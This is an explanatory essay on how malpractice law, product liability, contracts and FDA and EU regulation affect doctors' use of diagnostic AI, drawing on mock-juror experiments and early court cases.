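The law relies heavily on a doctor's approval as a safeguard, though it may be a weak one. When a doctor makes the final decision, an injured patient usually sues the doctor, and American regulators often do not regulate the program. One explanation for the poor record of medical expert systems is that this arrangement kept accurate programs out of hospitals, because doctors did not want to be sued over a program's advice.

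### Negligence, product liability and the standard of care

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice normally has to prove negligence, which means showing that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician, so a wrong diagnosis is not negligent if a competent doctor could have made the same mistake. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do, though courts in some states now use what a reasonable doctor would do.

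A patient can also sue the maker of a product. Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Even an excellent diagnostic program is sometimes wrong, so this rule could ruin the makers of such programs if courts treated every wrong answer as a defect.

Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's builders, wrote *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (1985) with Schaffner, a philosopher, and Meisel, a lawyer. They asked who should use programs that give medical advice, when they should use them, and what legal status the programs have. A program resembles a product because a company sells copies of it, and a service because it gives an opinion about a particular patient. Legal writers of the period generally expected courts to apply negligence rules as long as a doctor stood between the program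 and the patient.

Under those rules a doctor could be liable for following a program or for ignoring it. A doctor who follows bad advice is still responsible for the decision, and cannot blame the computer for an error that a competent doctor would have noticed. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989) warned in *Computers in medicine* that if programs became common, courts might treat failure to use one as a breach of professional custom. They added that a doctor might be liable for ignoring even an uncommon technology if it was accessible and made patients safer. The supreme court of Washington state had set a precedent in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), when it held eye doctors liable for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Other courts have rarely followed that decision.

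In the 1980s, doctors were unlikely to be held liable for ignoring a diagnostic program. Hardly any doctors used these programs, so a doctor who ignored them was following common practice.

### Why confirming usual care is the safest use

In a 2019 *JAMA* article, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined when a doctor who receives advice from an AI system would probably be liable. Liability depends on whether the advice is standard care, whether it is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

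| Program's advice | Right for the patient? | Doctor's response | Patient harmed? | Doctor probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Standard | Yes | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard | No | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard | No | Rejects | No | No |
| Unusual | Yes | Follows | No | No |
| Unusual | Yes | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Unusual | No | Follows | Yes | Yes |
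| Unusual | No | Rejects | No | No |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, and in both the doctor gave nonstandard care that harmed the patient. A doctor who always gives standard care is never liable in these cases, whatever the program advises.

Liability can separate the doctor's interest widely from the patient's. In a hypothetical case, a program recommends unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If the doctor always follows it, 20 patients come to harm and all of them have a good legal claim, whereas if the doctor always rejects it, 80 come to harm and none has a good claim.

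According to MedTech Dive's summary of the article, doctors may therefore have an incentive to use AI only to confirm decisions they have already made. Advice used this way changes no decisions, so it has no value by the strict definition that Coiera borrowed. The example exaggerates the problem, because many injured patients never sue. The standard of care can also change, and Price, Gerke and Cohen expected that using AI might eventually become part of it.

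### What mock jurors thought of the doctor

American juries decide whether a doctor acted reasonably, so the theory is right only if jurors think as it assumes. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this in March 2020 and analysed answers from 1,356 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had a program's advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The standard dose was 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual dose was 4,500 mg. The treatment harmed her in every version of the story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

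*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans in 2023 and 2024. It included 248 German doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case.

| Dose given | Dose the program advised | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
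|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, agreeing with the program raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who rejected unusual advice was no safer than one who followed it, which contradicts the theory. In the 2023 American sample, both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points, but the pattern was the same. German doctors gave about equally high ratings to a colleague who followed the program's advice, whether it was standard or unusual.

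These results suggest that a doctor would not greatly increase their legal risk by following a program's unusual advice. But participants read a short story and gave ratings alone, without hearing opposing expert witnesses, arguing with other jurors or reaching a verdict. Every doctor in the story had received a program's advice, so the experiments did not test whether a doctor would face less legal risk without a program.

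### When the program sees what the radiologist missed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI* in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. When the description mentioned no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did. When the AI had found it, 73% did, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

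A program can therefore make a missed diagnosis harder to defend, but it should also reduce the number of missed diagnoses. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds, and every patient sues. At 56%, the radiologist loses 5.6 cases on average. Now suppose a program flags eight of the ten and the radiologist accepts six of those flags. Four bleeds are still missed, two of them flagged and two not, and the expected number of lost cases is

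2 × 0.73 + 2 × 0.50 = 2.5

The remaining cases are slightly harder to defend on average, but the total risk has fallen by more than half. A radiologist who thinks only about cases where the program was right and they were wrong will overestimate that risk.

The radiologist may also order a further scan whenever the program flags something. Bernstein worries about this defensive medicine, which costs money and frightens patients. It could be very common when a condition is rare, because most flags are then false. A doctor who dismisses such flags is usually right, but a jury hears only about the flag that turned out to be true. Jurors in the experiment were more lenient when told how often the AI made mistakes. Among those told how often its negative results were wrong, only a third sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding.

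The order of reading also affects whether jurors find a radiologist at fault. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI on a brain scan. The radiologist had read the scan either once, with the AI's result, or twice, first without it and then with it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that about 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading and 53% after two. Two readings take more time, however, and much of the benefit in the Swedish mammography trial came from radiologists reading less, so reducing legal risk this way could cancel the saving that made the software worth buying.

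### The lawsuits so far

Court decisions are better evidence than experiments, but few exist. For *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) screened 803 American cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some outside medicine. The medical decisions fell into three groups.

- Software that manages care. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court allowed a claim that a badly designed screen in drug-management software had misled doctors about what they had scheduled.
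- Advice on a particular patient. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, doctors relied on a heart-screening program that classified a young adult as normal despite a family history of heart defects. The patient died weeks later.
- Software inside a device. In one case, a mistake in reprogramming an infusion pump gave a patient a fatal dose of morphine.

*Sampson*, decided in Alabama in 2023, comes closest to the situation doctors fear. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial because they had arguably failed to question the program's result. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence left the final decision to doctors.

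Mello and Guha found that patients struggle to win lawsuits against developers. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it is not a physical object. A patient usually has to identify the particular fault in the design, which is very hard when the model is opaque. Federal law also blocks claims in state courts over some devices that the FDA has reviewed. Suing the doctor is difficult too, because the patient has to show that it was unreasonable to follow the program or to depart from it.

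Because there were few court decisions, doctors who avoided diagnostic programs were reacting to a possible threat rather than a record of colleagues losing in court. The scarcity of decisions does not prove that the risk is small, since most malpractice claims settle, often without a published judgment, and unused programs cannot lead to lawsuits.

Kumar and Cornacchio (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describe claims that TruDi, an AI-assisted navigation system for sinus surgery, misidentified patients' anatomy and contributed to strokes. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, a user alleges that ChatGPT's health guidance contributed to a near-fatal emergency. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* says the case may be the first to test whether product liability covers a chatbot's design. Bettelheim reports that, as of November 2026, there were still few precedents on how AI changes a doctor's liability.

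### How contracts move the risk

A vendor can protect itself from liability by contract. A licence like the one in *Sampson* makes the doctor responsible for every decision. The contract can also include an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to pay the other's losses. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from a hospital and a vendor, and the court divides the blame equally. Each would normally pay $500,000, but if the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it pays the whole million, including the half that was due to faulty software.

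Mello and Guha point out that many AI companies are competing for hospitals' business, so hospitals can instead insist on a clause that makes developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for misuse. A small clinic probably has less bargaining power. Hospitals also cannot count on insurance to cover what developers don't, because some insurers have narrowed their cover for AI or excluded it, according to Kumar and Cornacchio.

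The American Medical Association wants legislators to change this. Its October 2026 framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended, and to make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It also argued that a hospital should be responsible if it requires doctors to use a particular product. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from these changes. Its argument is strongest when a doctor cannot check the information a program used, such as incomplete laboratory results. A general shield is harder to justify, because it would give doctors less reason to check advice when they can.

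### American regulation and the doctor who can intervene

The FDA can regulate software as a medical device. In a 1987 draft policy, it proposed not to regulate most advice programs if "competent human intervention" came before their output affected a patient. For example, a doctor could reject QMR's list of diagnoses, whereas a computer-controlled pump delivered its dose directly to the patient. The FDA never finalized the draft and withdrew it in 2005.

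Congress wrote a similar idea into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions that decision support has to meet to fall outside device regulation:

- it does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a test or monitoring device
- it displays or analyses medical information
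- it gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the program.

A program like MYCIN might have passed because it worked from typed answers and could display its rules. Software that reads mammograms or photographs of the eye fails the first condition, no matter how well its results are explained.

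The FDA interpreted these conditions strictly in its 2022 guidance. A program generally had to offer a list of options, because one specific recommendation counted as a directive. But Kawamoto had found that decision support was more likely to succeed when it recommended an action. The guidance also excluded programs for urgent decisions from the exemption, because the FDA thought a hurried clinician may have no time to review the reasoning. On a strict reading, this would make many sepsis alarms medical devices, yet Epic's model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation.

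In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the first of these positions. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It did not explain how developers should decide whether only one is appropriate. Its approach to urgent decisions is essentially unchanged. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance never mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI. Covington adds that the guidance leaves open how chatbots for clinicians could qualify.

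In August, the FDA (2026) began to address that question in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes to judge these devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The second measure is familiar from other devices. The first treats human review as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than the 1987 idea did. A doctor's ability to intervene is weak protection, since doctors in the simulation by Biro's group missed most of the planted errors.

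### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Under the older rules, makers could certify much of this software themselves. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do, up to class III if it could cause death.

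The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need such an assessment, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028, and a month later it proposed that most of them no longer apply directly to medical devices. Separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

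The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to injured patients. It covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and this can include a defect introduced by a later update under the maker's control. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume one if the patient shows that it is likely. A maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, so a licence that leaves every decision to the doctor would not by itself defeat a claim. The directive removes several obstacles that Mello and Guha found in American courts. Doctors remain subject to each country's negligence law.

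### How far law explains non-use

Some doctors worry about being sued. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Lawyers may add to the worry. Mello told Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care* that lawyers were strongly warning clients about liability, though she had not found them advising against using AI. She feared the warnings would make hospitals too cautious.

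There is little sign that the law stopped the early systems. MYCIN's builders did not list it among their reasons for keeping the program off the wards. The doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed thought serious malpractice problems were slightly unlikely. Lawsuits were not among the three main obstacles that Clyma and Lancaster found when English hospitals abandoned the Leeds program, and American malpractice law did not apply there. Regulation is an even weaker explanation, because the FDA chose not to regulate programs like QMR.

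Doctors' use of these tools has also changed a great deal while the law stayed much the same. Emergency doctors used one abdominal pain program far more after it became faster. Radiologists took up computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms after Medicare paid more for it, even though a mark they dismissed could become evidence against them. OpenEvidence gained hundreds of thousands of users while the liability of doctors who rely on such tools was still unsettled. AI scribes have spread despite lawsuits. In two that Kumar and Cornacchio describe, patients accuse Californian health systems of recording visits without proper consent.

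Scribes and reference tools may have spread because they carry less legal risk than a program that names the diagnosis, and liability may have influenced which tools companies chose to build. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye test, does make a diagnosis, but its maker has said that it accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance, which should remove much of the doctor's fear. The FDA had also authorised it. Clinics still used such tests very little, probably in large part because of payment.

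Law is a much bigger obstacle for programs that act without a doctor. However accurate it was, Doctronic's chatbot could not legally renew prescriptions in Utah until the state waived its requirements.

Liability can also make a program worse after a hospital has adopted it. In a 2011 article in *Health Affairs*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported that vendors sharply limited hospitals' ability to remove drug warnings for fear of being sued over injuries that a missing warning could have prevented. The surplus warnings added to alert fatigue. Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that vendors could offer fewer, better-targeted warnings without a high risk of litigation.
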